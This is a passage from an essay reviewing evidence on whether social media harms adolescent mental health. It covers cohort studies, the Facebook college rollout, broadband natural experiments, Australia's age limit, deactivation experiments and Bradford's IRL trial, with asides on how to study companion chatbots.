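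- In Greater Manchester, Cheng and colleagues found no link from social media use to later symptoms of depression and anxiety, in boys or in girls. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge this study in an endnote, and have asked for its data and code.

Haidt and Rausch nevertheless call the forward relationship "robust". That is too strong for hours of use. The American data support the relationship, but several other cohorts don't, and the countries, years, ages and questions differ so much that nobody can say why the results disagree.

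### Does distress come first?

Odgers made the opposite claim, that distress predicts use, in one sentence of her *Nature* review. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't show this. The *Nature* sentence has only one citation. The other two studies come from an essay she wrote for The Atlantic that May, as noted in a footnote in After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*.

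The study she cited in *Nature* is *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms Among Adolescents*, by Heffer, Good and colleagues (2019). They surveyed 597 Ontario pupils twice, a year apart, about their hours of use and depressive symptoms. Puukko's team followed 2,891 Finnish teenagers from about age 13 to 19. The table shows the standardised paths from both studies beside results for the last interval between surveys in Nagata's 2025 study, with 95% intervals where the researchers reported them on the same scale.

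| Group | Model | Use to later depression | Depression to later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian girls | Plain | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.07) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Canadian boys | Plain | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.22) |
| Finnish teenagers | Within-person | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| American children | Within-person | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.00 (−0.003 to 0.02) |

The Canadian girls fit Odgers's claim, but the boys don't. The boys' forward path only just missed statistical significance (*p* = .051) and was slightly larger than the girls' reverse path, so Haidt and Rausch are right to point to it. However, they also describe the study as suggesting a reciprocal relationship, which would require both paths in the same people. The study doesn't suggest that for girls, the group they worry about most.

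After Babel's longer reply adds that girls' social media use in the first year had a raw correlation of 0.25 with their depression in the second. This correlation isn't adjusted for the girls' age or how depressed they already were. Older girls in the sample were more depressed a year later, and they may well have also used social media more.

Heffer and colleagues surveyed the Canadian adolescents only twice, too few times to fit a within-person model. Any of their paths could therefore arise in the same way as Ben and Dan's, which weakens the study as evidence for either camp. They also followed 1,132 university students for six years and found no link in either direction.

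The Finnish result is weaker support for Odgers than it first appears. The reverse path was barely significant (*p* = .039) and lost significance when Puukko and colleagues adjusted for gender and family finances (*p* = .060). About 40% of the teenagers took part only once. Haidt and Rausch object that the survey asked about emailing and messaging instead of time, and After Babel compares this to studying sugar by asking only about fruit. The survey did not measure time, but two of its four questions covered following friends' profiles and pictures and sharing photos on services such as Instagram, which is close to what people worry about.

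Odgers's third source is the Hancock meta-analysis. In its longitudinal studies of psychological distress, the average was −0.04 for use predicting later distress and 0.00 for distress predicting later use, and both intervals included zero. That supports her claim that use doesn't predict distress, but not her claim that distress predicts use.

*Longitudinal associations between problematic social media use and depressive symptoms* (Raudsepp and Kais, 2019) would have been a better source for her. Raudsepp and Kais followed 397 girls and found that depressive symptoms predicted growth in problematic use (β = 0.23), but problematic use did not predict growth in symptoms.

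After Babel responds by citing three studies, and concludes that they found the forward path and no reverse path. Only Nagata's tested both. Grund and Luciana, also using ABCD data, tested only the reverse path and found that earlier symptoms didn't predict later social media use (β = 0.01). Riehm and colleagues tested only the forward path, in 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day were 1.6 times as likely as non-users to have symptoms such as depression and anxiety, but no behaviour problems, a year later. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, but they had measured it a year before they measured social media use, so some of the heavy users may have become depressed in between.

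Odgers's sentence is therefore too sweeping as a summary of the field. Distress seems to come first in some samples, mostly of girls, but in the American data social media use comes first. Evidence for one direction does not count against the other, because both can operate at once.

### Hours, scales and content

Nearly all these studies rely on teenagers' guesses about their own use. Puukko and colleagues warn that such guesses only moderately reflect actual use, and that most people guess too low. If a teenager always guesses an hour too low, this doesn't affect a within-person model, because it compares each guess with her usual level, which is also an hour too low. Errors that vary from year to year are a bigger problem. Suppose teenagers' real use typically changes by half an hour from one year to the next, and each guess is typically off by an hour in either direction. Guessing error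 would then account for almost nine-tenths of the variation in recorded change, and a study could easily miss a real effect.

Error in the depression scores can make social media use appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that use doesn't affect depression, but heavier users are already more depressed (a correlation of 0.3), and that depression is fairly stable from year to year (0.7). If 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects true differences, a plain cross-lagged model will still show a forward path of about 0.04, because adjusting for an imperfect score only partly adjusts for depression. That is too small to explain the 0.15 found for Canadian boys, but it would count as a small effect by the benchmarks in Nagata's study, which start at 0.03.

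Scales of problematic use raise a different difficulty. The *Pediatrics* study used a version of the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, with six questions scored from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"). They cover:

- constantly thinking about social media
- needing more and more time on it
- using it to lift a bad mood
- feeling irritable or restless without it
- failing to cut back
- letting it cause conflict with school or family.

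A girl who becomes depressed has more bad moods to lift, and irritability can be a symptom of depression in teenagers. If her answers to those two questions each go up by two points, her average score rises by 0.67, even if she spends no more time on her phone. The average across the sample was only about 2. Some of the apparent cycle between compulsive use and depression could appear because the compulsive-use score partly measures depression.

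Two features of the study count against that being the whole explanation. Caregivers rated the depression while the adolescents rated their own use, so one person's gloomy answers can't have inflated both. Anxious teenagers are also restless, so overlapping questions should have produced some cycle with anxiety too, but Dolan reports that the researchers did not find one. Still, researchers should not read these scores as a better measure of hours. Another ABCD analysis, described in HealthDay's *problematic screen use in early adolescence tied to poor mental health* (2026), linked problematic use at 11 and 12 to more depressive symptoms a year later. *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (Remondi, La Tona and colleagues, 2026) reports links in both directions. Both findings are about a troubled relationship with social media,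 and they don't show what would happen if an ordinary user cut back by an hour.

The number of hours teenagers spend on social media doesn't show what they do there. Puukko and colleagues cite a survey of Icelandic adolescents in which passive scrolling was associated with more depressed mood and active communication with less. If a teenager replaces an hour of one with an hour of the other, a study that records only hours will miss the change.

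### What a chatbot cohort would need

Reverse causation is likely to be a bigger problem for studies of companion chatbots than it was for studies of Instagram. Puukko and colleagues describe two rival explanations for a link between social media and depression: displacement, in which time online replaces time spent with friends or exercising, and compensation, in which people who are already struggling go online for relief or company. Compensation is especially likely with companion chatbots because they are designed to provide company.

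A cohort study can separate these explanations only if it records the order of events, and yearly surveys are far too infrequent for that. A student who feels lonely on Friday evening may open the app within minutes, feel better by midnight and skip a party on Saturday. A questionnaire the following spring would show some loneliness and some use, but not which came first. Nagata and colleagues recommend daily diaries and phone sensing for social media research, because states such as rumination can change over days or weeks. Researchers studying chatbots should likewise ask about loneliness and time with friends every day or every week, for months.

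Researchers should also measure use from logs, with the users' consent, because users' own estimates would hide the small week-to-week changes that matter. Unlike a phone's record of screen time, chatbot logs contain the conversation, so a researcher can tell an hour of algebra from an hour with a simulated boyfriend. Questions about dependence need care because an item like "I talk to it when I feel lonely" partly measures loneliness, and so will probably predict loneliness even if using the chatbot doesn't cause it.

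Panel studies of companion chatbot users should report change within a person, that is, whether someone who talks to the chatbot more than usual this week is lonelier than usual next week. These studies will still have trouble detecting a steady harm or benefit in people who talk to a chatbot every night throughout the study, because the effect is already part of their usual level of loneliness. To detect it, researchers would have to start surveying people before they download the app.

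## Facebook's arrival at American colleges, and other natural experiments

When Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, the American College Health Association had been asking students the same questions about their mental health for four years. It kept asking them as the site spread from college to college, and after it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used those surveys to study what happened to students' mental health when Facebook reached their college.

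"Social Media and Mental Health" works out when Facebook opened at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of the site's front page, and matches those dates to more than 430,000 survey responses from 2000 to 2008. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so nobody knows which respondents had accounts. But most students joined quickly, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had about 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. Students at other colleges couldn't join until Facebook opened there, because the site required an email address from a participating college.

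### Difference-in-differences

Harvard students differ from community college students in many ways besides Facebook, so comparing colleges that had it with colleges that didn't would mislead. So would comparing one college before and after, because students' mental health may have been changing everywhere. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Here is an invented example with two colleges, in which higher scores again mean lower mood:

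| Average low-mood score | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield (gets Facebook in autumn 2004) | 12 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
| Southfield (still without Facebook) | 10 | 11 | +1 |

Northfield's score rose by 1.5 points, but Southfield's rose by 1 point without Facebook. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.5 points, or 0.1 SD if the SD is 5. The 2-point gap before Facebook arrived isn't part of the effect.

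This calculation assumes that without Facebook, Northfield's score would also have risen by 1 point. Nobody can directly check this assumption, which is called parallel trends. The result also depends on stating the assumption in points rather than percentages. Southfield's score rose by 10%. If Northfield's would have risen by 10% anyway, it would have reached 13.2, and Facebook's effect would be only 0.3 points. If the two colleges had started with the same score, both versions of the assumption would give the same answer.

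The real study had four groups of colleges, which got Facebook in successive semesters from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. With several groups, the standard regression partly compares colleges that just got Facebook with colleges that already had it. If Facebook is still worsening students' mental health at the earlier colleges, subtracting the change there hides some of the harm. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons. All four showed harm that grew over time.

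### How large the effect was

In the researchers' preferred analysis, Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Other sets of controls gave estimates between 0.077 and 0.137. Symptoms of depression and anxiety rose most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed. Braghieri and colleagues offer several ways to picture the size of the effect:

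- It is about 22% of the effect of losing a job.
- It is about 84% of the gap in mental health between students with and without credit card debt.
- It amounts to about 2 more students in every 100 with depression, on top of a starting rate of 25.
- It equals about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019.

The last figure is the easiest to quote but the least certain. To get it, the researchers estimate that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with severe depression by 2.96 percentage points, then divide this by a total rise of 12.15 points. They assume that students kept using Facebook about as much as in 2004 and 2005, that its effect stayed the same, and that harm did not build up over the years. They call these assumptions strong, and their own results cast doubt on the assumption that harm did not build up. Five semesters of access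 to Facebook raised a student's chance of a recent depression diagnosis by about 32%, and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%.

If the three assumptions held, nearly all of Facebook's contribution would have come by about 2006, too early to explain an increase that began around 2012. Anyone who blames social media for that increase has to argue that its effects grew later or spread to younger people, and this study can't show either.

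The most likely mechanism is unfavourable comparison with other students. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, who may have felt they were missing out. After Facebook arrived, students also thought their classmates drank more, although actual drinking changed much less. Chatbots don't show users a stream of classmates at parties, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect the same harm from them.

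The researchers found no signs that Facebook had simply made students more willing to admit to depression. Students left the mental health questions blank as often as before, and they did not report more sexual assaults or illegal drug use, which also carry a stigma.

### Harvard first, community colleges last

Facebook started with elite universities rather than choosing colleges at random, and students at those universities already had worse mental health than students at the colleges that came later. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, pointed out that this initial gap between the first and last groups of colleges was about as large as the effect the study reports. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, takes the study seriously but doubts that, without Facebook, students' mental health at places like Harvard and Duke would have followed the same trend as at community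 colleges.

The result depends heavily on that comparison. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Without the last group, the estimate is also no longer statistically significant. These checks don't show that the effect disappears, since 0.059 is well within sampling error of the full-sample estimate of 0.085.

Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students were at higher risk of mental illness and had Facebook the longest. Eckles answered that this higher risk is exactly why the students' mental health might have changed differently even without Facebook. His argument is stronger, because Braghieri and colleagues explained why the effect might be larger at elite colleges but didn't show that the comparison is fair.

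The study has two better defences. The first is that the groups of colleges showed no sign of diverging in the semesters before Facebook arrived, although Eckles notes that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a good deal of divergence. The second compares students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, a Harvard first-year had had access to Facebook for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer access did worse, and different trends at different colleges can't explain that. Something else would have had to widen the gap between older and younger students just as Facebook arrived. That is possible, but the comparison makes it harder to dismiss the whole result as a difference between Harvard and community colleges. Even so, 0.085 is only a rough guide to the size of the harm.

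### An early Facebook, used by adults

The Facebook of 2004 and 2005 had profiles and lists of friends, but no news feed. Haidt and Rausch concede that this text-based site, which students used on computers, differed substantially from today's platforms. Braghieri and colleagues reply that people still use social media to present flattering versions of their lives to people they know. They think ranked feeds, video and smartphones may have made comparison worse, but that comparing oneself with a wider public might weaken the effect. Their data can't show whether the effect is now stronger or weaker.

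The study also doesn't show how Facebook affects 13-year-olds. The effect was weaker among younger students and first-years. That might be because they had had access to Facebook for less time, but it doesn't support the idea that younger users are harmed more.

Whole colleges got Facebook at once, so the study's estimate has the great advantage of including harm to students who never joined but whose friends did. Haidt and Rausch argue that such group effects could be much larger than the effects on individual users. The college study offers little sign of this. It found an effect of 0.07 SD on severe depression, close to the 0.09 SD effect on feeling depressed in an experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that direct use may therefore account for most of the harm, but warn that the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

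### Faster internet

Haidt and Rausch also rely on studies of high-speed internet, which arrived in different places at different times. In Spain, for example, the former telephone monopoly Telefónica laid fibre sooner in some provinces than in others. By 2019 Málaga had 156 installed fibre lines per 100 inhabitants, while Lugo had 62. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) argues that history and politics explain these differences better than income does, which makes it fair to compare provinces with more fibre to the rest.

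*Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025) used Italian hospital records in a similar way. *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022) studied German adults, and *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) studied American adolescents from 2009 to 2019.

| Country and study | Who | Change with more or faster internet |
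|---|---|---|
| Germany, Golin | Adults | Worse self-reported mental health in women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, but not in men |
| Italy, Donati and colleagues | People born 1985–1995 | Mental disorders up by 0.08 SD, with no effect on people born 1974–1984 |
| Spain, Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues | Ages 15 to 19 | 13.3% more mental health and behavioural cases in hospital records, entirely among girls |
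| United States, Churchill and Johnson | Adolescents | 9.3% to 16.5% more suicidal thoughts, especially among girls |

The Spanish and American percentages are for a one-SD increase in internet access, so they can't be compared directly with the Italian 0.08, which is in SDs of mental disorders. The Spanish study also found that cases of self-harm and attempted suicide among girls aged 15 to 19 more than doubled with a one-SD increase in fibre. Haidt and Rausch add an English study that found lower well-being, particularly among heavy users, and another American study that found more suicides.

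These results are hard to explain by reverse causation, because teenagers' unhappiness doesn't determine where a telephone company lays cable. Hospital records also help to answer the objection that reading about depression online makes people more willing to report it, because the Italian effect appeared in emergency and compulsory admissions too.

But fast internet brings much more than social media. Spanish teenagers got Instagram, Netflix, HBO and TikTok during the same years as fibre, along with faster games and pornography. Fibre also replaced slower broadband, and many teenagers could already open Instagram at home or on a phone without it. The Italian data cover 2001 to 2013, and Facebook was not open to the general public for nearly half of that time. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that most of these studies measure broadband, not social media, but they consider it reasonable to assume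 that broadband greatly increased time on social media, because photos and videos loaded so slowly before. Even if it did, we still don't know how much of the harm came from social media.

The evidence on mechanisms doesn't settle whether social media is responsible either. In Spain, fibre broadband was associated with more compulsive internet use and less time for sleep, homework, family and friends. Streaming could explain any of these as easily as Instagram could. Churchill and Johnson found more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among American girls, which suggests social media played a part, but the Spanish study found no effect on online bullying.

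By contrast, *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico, 2024) found fewer suicides in American counties that gained broadband, probably because poverty and unemployment fell. The benefit was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64, so it doesn't contradict the findings about teenagers. But it shows that broadband studies measure the net effect of everything broadband brings, including jobs for parents. If those jobs also helped teenagers, the net effect would understate the harm teenagers suffered online.

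### Australia's age limit

In December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Haidt and Rausch support the policy. It gives researchers a natural experiment in removing social media from a whole age group, which trials that pay individuals to quit cannot reproduce.

So far the law has reduced social media use very little. A team at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, led by the public health researcher Courtney Barnes, questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of the adolescents had met an age check, but the most common checks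 asked them to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots by the end of July. This is weak evidence about whether chatbots would replace social media, because most teenagers were still using social media.

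These early results cover access and use, not mental health, and weak enforcement will make any effect on mental health hard to detect. If 15% of under-16s stopped using the platforms and each improved by 0.2 SD, the average gain across the age group would be 0.03 SD. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

Evaluators also need a comparison group, and each candidate has drawbacks:

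- **Australians aged 16 and 17** can still have accounts, but they may lose contact with younger friends who leave. Their use may also have been on a different trend, because teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older.
- **Teenagers just either side of their sixteenth birthday** are almost identical, but the younger ones get access within weeks. Comparing them can't show what several years without an account would do.
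- **Teenagers in other countries** avoid both problems, but their schools, economies and other policies may change in different ways.

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws. If they enforce these laws at different times, researchers could compare the earlier countries with the later ones, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. The Newcastle researchers expect the full effects in Australia may take years to appear.

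Natural experiments like these depend on data from before the change. The Newcastle team could measure how use changed because it had questioned the same teenagers before December 2025. The Facebook study was possible only because a health survey had started years earlier for other reasons and kept its questions the same until 2008. Researchers who hope to learn from a future age limit on companion chatbots, or from a company's withdrawal of a popular model, need to start asking users about their mental health and chatbot use before anyone announces the date.

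## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a platform, pay a random selection of them to stay off it for several weeks, and then ask everyone how they feel. Because the selection is random, the experiment doesn't need the parallel-trends assumption behind the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow have led two of the largest such experiments, both in the weeks before American elections.

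### The price of four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues advertised on Facebook in autumn 2018 for people to join a study about "internet browsing". The advertisement didn't mention leaving Facebook, so it was unlikely to attract mainly people who already wanted to quit. The researchers asked 2,743 users to name the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

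A computer had already drawn a secret offer for each person. Anyone who asked for less than the offer had to leave and received the full offer, while everyone else stayed. Under these rules, people did best by asking for the lowest amount they would accept. A woman who would leave for $60 gains nothing by asking for $120, and if the offer is $102, she misses a deal she wanted.

Almost every offer was either $102 or nothing, so chance decided who left among the 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102. Of these, 580 got the $102 offer and 1,081 kept using Facebook. The researchers checked the leavers' profile pages about four times a day and found them deactivated 90% of the time. All but 24 of the 1,661 people completed the final survey.

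Leaving Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved by 0.12 SD, anxiety by 0.10 and depression by 0.09. These results came from questions about the previous four weeks. When the researchers texted people daily to ask how they felt at that moment, the differences were smaller and none was statistically significant.

About four in five people who left said the break had been good for them. One said, "I was way less stressed", while another felt "very cut off from people that I like".

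Even so, the typical user had wanted about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and after a month away, the amount users wanted for another four weeks fell by at most 14%. Someone can be slightly happier without Facebook and still want to be paid to give it up, because she would miss her cousin's wedding photos. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* similarly suggests of the later election study that the platforms may help people do useful things while causing "a very modest annoyance". Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know whether people's mood or the payment they ask for is the better guide to what is good for them.

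### A week off for everyone

For the 2020 presidential election, Allcott and Gentzkow joined a collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Some co-authors were Meta employees, but the outside academics took no pay and had final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They randomly assigned 27% to stay away for six weeks for $150, and the other 73%, the control group, to stay away for only the first week for $25. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of five extra weeks away.

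Because the controls were also paid to leave for a week, both groups had the same idea of what the study was about, and both could lose people who disliked deactivating. If the controls had carried on as usual, only the leavers would have known that the study was about quitting. Some might then have reported a better mood because they guessed that the researchers expected one, which is called a demand effect. Leavers who found deactivation annoying might also have dropped out, leaving mostly contented ones to answer the final survey.

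Although the controls also took a short break, the groups still differed in more than time away. The six-week leavers knew how long they had been away, and they were due $125 more than the controls, which might have cheered some of them up. Paying the controls $150 for their single week would have removed the difference in payment, but each control would have cost six times as much.

The break also did not entirely prevent differential attrition. The six-week group was about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. Allcott and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming that the extra people who finished were the ones in the best mood. Under that assumption, the improvement from leaving Facebook still held, but the effect of leaving Instagram could have been zero or slightly negative.

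Before and after the experiment, everyone answered three questions about how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The table shows how much better the people who left for six weeks felt than the control group.

| Improvement, in SDs | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
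| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

For the overall index, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 for Facebook and from about 0.01 to 0.07 for Instagram.

However, the emotional state index was only one of 61 outcomes in the researchers' plan, most of them political. If leaving had no effect on any of them, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. The researchers had therefore committed in advance to reporting *q*-values as well as *p*-values. A *q*-value is the share of false alarms to expect among results at least as strong as the one in question. The Facebook result has a *q*-value of 0.002. The Instagram result has a *p*-value of 0.016 but a *q*-value of 0.139, which is above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set.

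This correction is right for a reader who looks through all 61 outcomes for something interesting, but less clearly right for a parent who only wanted to know whether Instagram affects mood. The parent's answer shouldn't depend on how many questions about voting were in the same survey. Allcott and colleagues therefore report the result both with and without the correction. But the worst-case check on attrition also allows for no effect, so the Instagram result is suggestive at best.

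The most quoted result is that leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD (*p* = 0.002) among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the estimate for any other group. *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025) describes this as some of the best evidence so far that Instagram has a particularly large effect on young women. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, though, and the differences between the four groups of men and women were not quite significant (*p* = 0.062). Facebook showed the opposite age pattern, with a larger improvement in people over 35. The Instagram result fits what Haidt and Twenge would predict, but another trial would have to confirm it.

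### Would anyone notice?

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with those of psychological interventions such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD in a meta-analysis of 419 trials. Leaving Facebook improved it by about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15%. They also report that Republicans in their own sample scored 0.48 SD better than otherwise similar Democrats, and that the control group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it. Leaving either platform offset roughly half of that dip or more.

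Christopher Ferguson thinks effects this small don't support the idea that leaving helps. According to *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), he sets the threshold for distinguishing a real psychological effect from statistical noise at 0.21 SD, and the threshold for an effect people might begin to notice in their lives at 0.41 SD.

The higher threshold may be reasonable, but the average psychological intervention, at 0.27, would also fall below it. The lower threshold is wrong if "noise" means chance, because how much chance affects a result depends on how many people take part. With 17,802 completed surveys, the Facebook result is nearly four standard errors from zero.

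Ferguson also warns that large datasets make many "nonsense relationships" statistically significant. That is a good objection to surveys, but random assignment removes the confounding behind such links. Knowing that they have left Facebook can still bias participants' results, and researchers can't prevent this with a placebo as they can in a drug trial.

A very small bias of this kind would account for the whole improvement. Leaving Facebook raised the average answer on the five-step happiness question by 0.053 steps, the same increase we would see if one leaver in 19 answered one step higher because they expected a break to help.

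There is reason to doubt that this happened, because the mood questions were a small part of a long survey about politics, and Allcott and colleagues had found no evidence of demand effects in 2018. But the 2018 data also show why self-reports need checking. About a month after the experiment ended, leavers reported using the Facebook app 23% less than the controls did. Among iPhone owners who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant. The smaller size of the iPhone group may explain some of that difference, but some leavers may also have reported the habits they wanted to have.

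Ferguson adds that the three mood questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. The experiment can't show how many people, if any, would have avoided a diagnosis by leaving.

### Who takes the money

Meta showed the 2020 invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% completed the experiment. In the 2018 experiment, 39% of those who named a price for leaving Facebook wanted $102 or more, so the main comparison excluded them. The people most attached to Facebook are therefore largely missing from the results. They might gain more than average from leaving if their use is compulsive, or less if they rely on Facebook for company.

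Both experiments recruited only adults, so neither can show what happens when a 13-year-old leaves Instagram. The timing could also matter, though in 2020 the researchers found no significant difference between people who were more and less active in politics, which is some reason to think election news wasn't the main cause. Allcott and Gentzkow say their co-authors disagree about how far the results apply to other settings.

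We also don't know what a longer break would do. In 2018, the text messages showed no sign that the effect grew over the four weeks, but those estimates were too imprecise to show a trend clearly.

### Where the time went

Between a quarter and a third of the participants in the election study let the researchers track their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it, and their total app time did not detectably fall. They spent a few more minutes on each of several other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter.

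The Instagram estimate therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps on the phone. If TikTok were just as bad for people's mood, the estimate would be close to zero even if social media as a whole did a lot of harm. Allcott and Gentzkow accept that an experiment restricting more apps could have found larger effects.

The phone data are also evidence against the idea that people felt better because they had more time for friends. People who left Instagram did not spend less time on their phones on average, so any improvement in their mood probably came from no longer seeing what was on Instagram.

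The people who left Facebook in 2018 instead said that they spent less time on other social media too, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Some of this difference may be real. The researchers had warned them that using a Facebook login for another app would reactivate their account, which could have put them off other apps, and the 2020 experiment took place during the pandemic, when there was less to do offline. But the 2018 leavers were estimating whether they had done more or less of each activity than usual, whereas the 2020 figures came from participants' phones. Anyone who repeats the design with a chatbot, as researchers have since done with ChatGPT, needs to record what people use instead.

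### Survey methods checked against the experiments

Researchers can also use these experiments to directly test the survey methods behind most of the dispute, by applying those methods to the same people and comparing the results with the experimental ones.

In 2018, Allcott and colleagues compared the well-being of heavier and lighter Facebook users before running an experiment that paid some of them to leave. A difference in use as large as the one the experiment later produced was associated with a difference in well-being of about 0.23 SD. The experiment found an effect of 0.09 SD. Adjusting for income, age, sex, education, race and politics reduced the survey estimate somewhat, but it remained significantly larger than the experimental one. Reverse causation or confounding could explain the gap.

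The election study suggests that researchers can't correct for surveys' exaggeration of harm by dividing every estimate by the same number, such as two and a half. Allcott and colleagues tried two standard methods on its data: comparing different people while adjusting for their characteristics, and following the same people over time. Both gave estimates that differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Some even had the wrong sign, so a researcher with only the survey answers could have concluded that using a platform improves people's mood when the experiment showed that leaving it does.

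The failure of the second method is more worrying, because cohort studies can usually do no better than follow the same person over time. The test is an imperfect match for those studies, since it covers adults over a few months and the cohorts follow teenagers for years. A survey may also pick up the effects of years of use, which five weeks away can't undo. That could explain why a survey estimate is larger than an experimental one, but it less easily explains why the two would have opposite signs.

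### Leaving alone and leaving together

In the 2020 experiment, about 5,400 of an estimated 172 million American Facebook users were offered money to leave the platform for six weeks. Nearly all their friends stayed, so the experiment measured the effect of leaving without them. Statisticians call it interference when one person's use, or leaving, affects other people's outcomes.

Suppose a student, Maya, has friends who arrange everything on Instagram. She rates her social life at 5 out of 10. If she leaves alone, she misses invitations and her rating falls to 4. If they all leave, they start visiting each other and it rises to 7. Researchers who paid only Maya to leave would conclude that Instagram is good for her, but they would conclude the opposite if they removed it from the whole group. The error can also go the other way. If the friends met less often without Instagram, everyone leaving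 could be worse than Maya leaving alone.

Leonardo Bursztyn, an economist, and his colleagues found evidence that many students see themselves in Maya's position. They asked American college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. On average, the students wanted to be paid to quit alone, but were willing to pay to have their fellow students quit with them. This helps explain why people keep using platforms they say they would rather not have.

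Bursztyn's team measured what students would pay for a campus without TikTok, which the students had to imagine. This doesn't show that anyone's mental health would improve. In Allcott's study, people who had spent a month off Facebook asked for less money to stay off it than they had before, which suggests that people don't fully know in advance what leaving will be like.

A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, comes closer to measuring what happens when friends cut down together. Amy Orben leads it with Dan Lewer, a public health consultant at the Bradford Institute for Health Research. *The IRL Trial* (2026), its entry in the ISRCTN public register of trials, gives a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools. The researchers will randomise whole year groups, so most of a pupil's classmates will face the same limits. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils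 in half of the year groups to one hour of social media a day, with none between 9pm and 7am. In the other year groups, the same app will only record pupils' use. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils will report in a standard questionnaire.

The trial also avoids much of the substitution problem. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, eight platforms, including TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube, share the one-hour limit, so a pupil can't simply swap one for another. WhatsApp is exempt because many families depend on it. Earlier research in the city suggests that teenagers as young as 13 average three hours a day on social media. If so, the limit would cut their use by about two hours a day, compared with 37 and 20 minutes in the election study.

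Randomising year groups reduces the trial's statistical power, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels, and so tend to have similar moods. If just 1% of the variation in anxiety is between year groups, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for each pupil's initial anxiety. It would probably miss an effect of 0.06 SD.

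The trial also won't show how much it matters that friends cut down together. To measure that, the researchers would need a third group of pupils who face the limits while their classmates don't. As with Facebook, blinding is impossible. IRL stands for "in real life", and pupils who know that could easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

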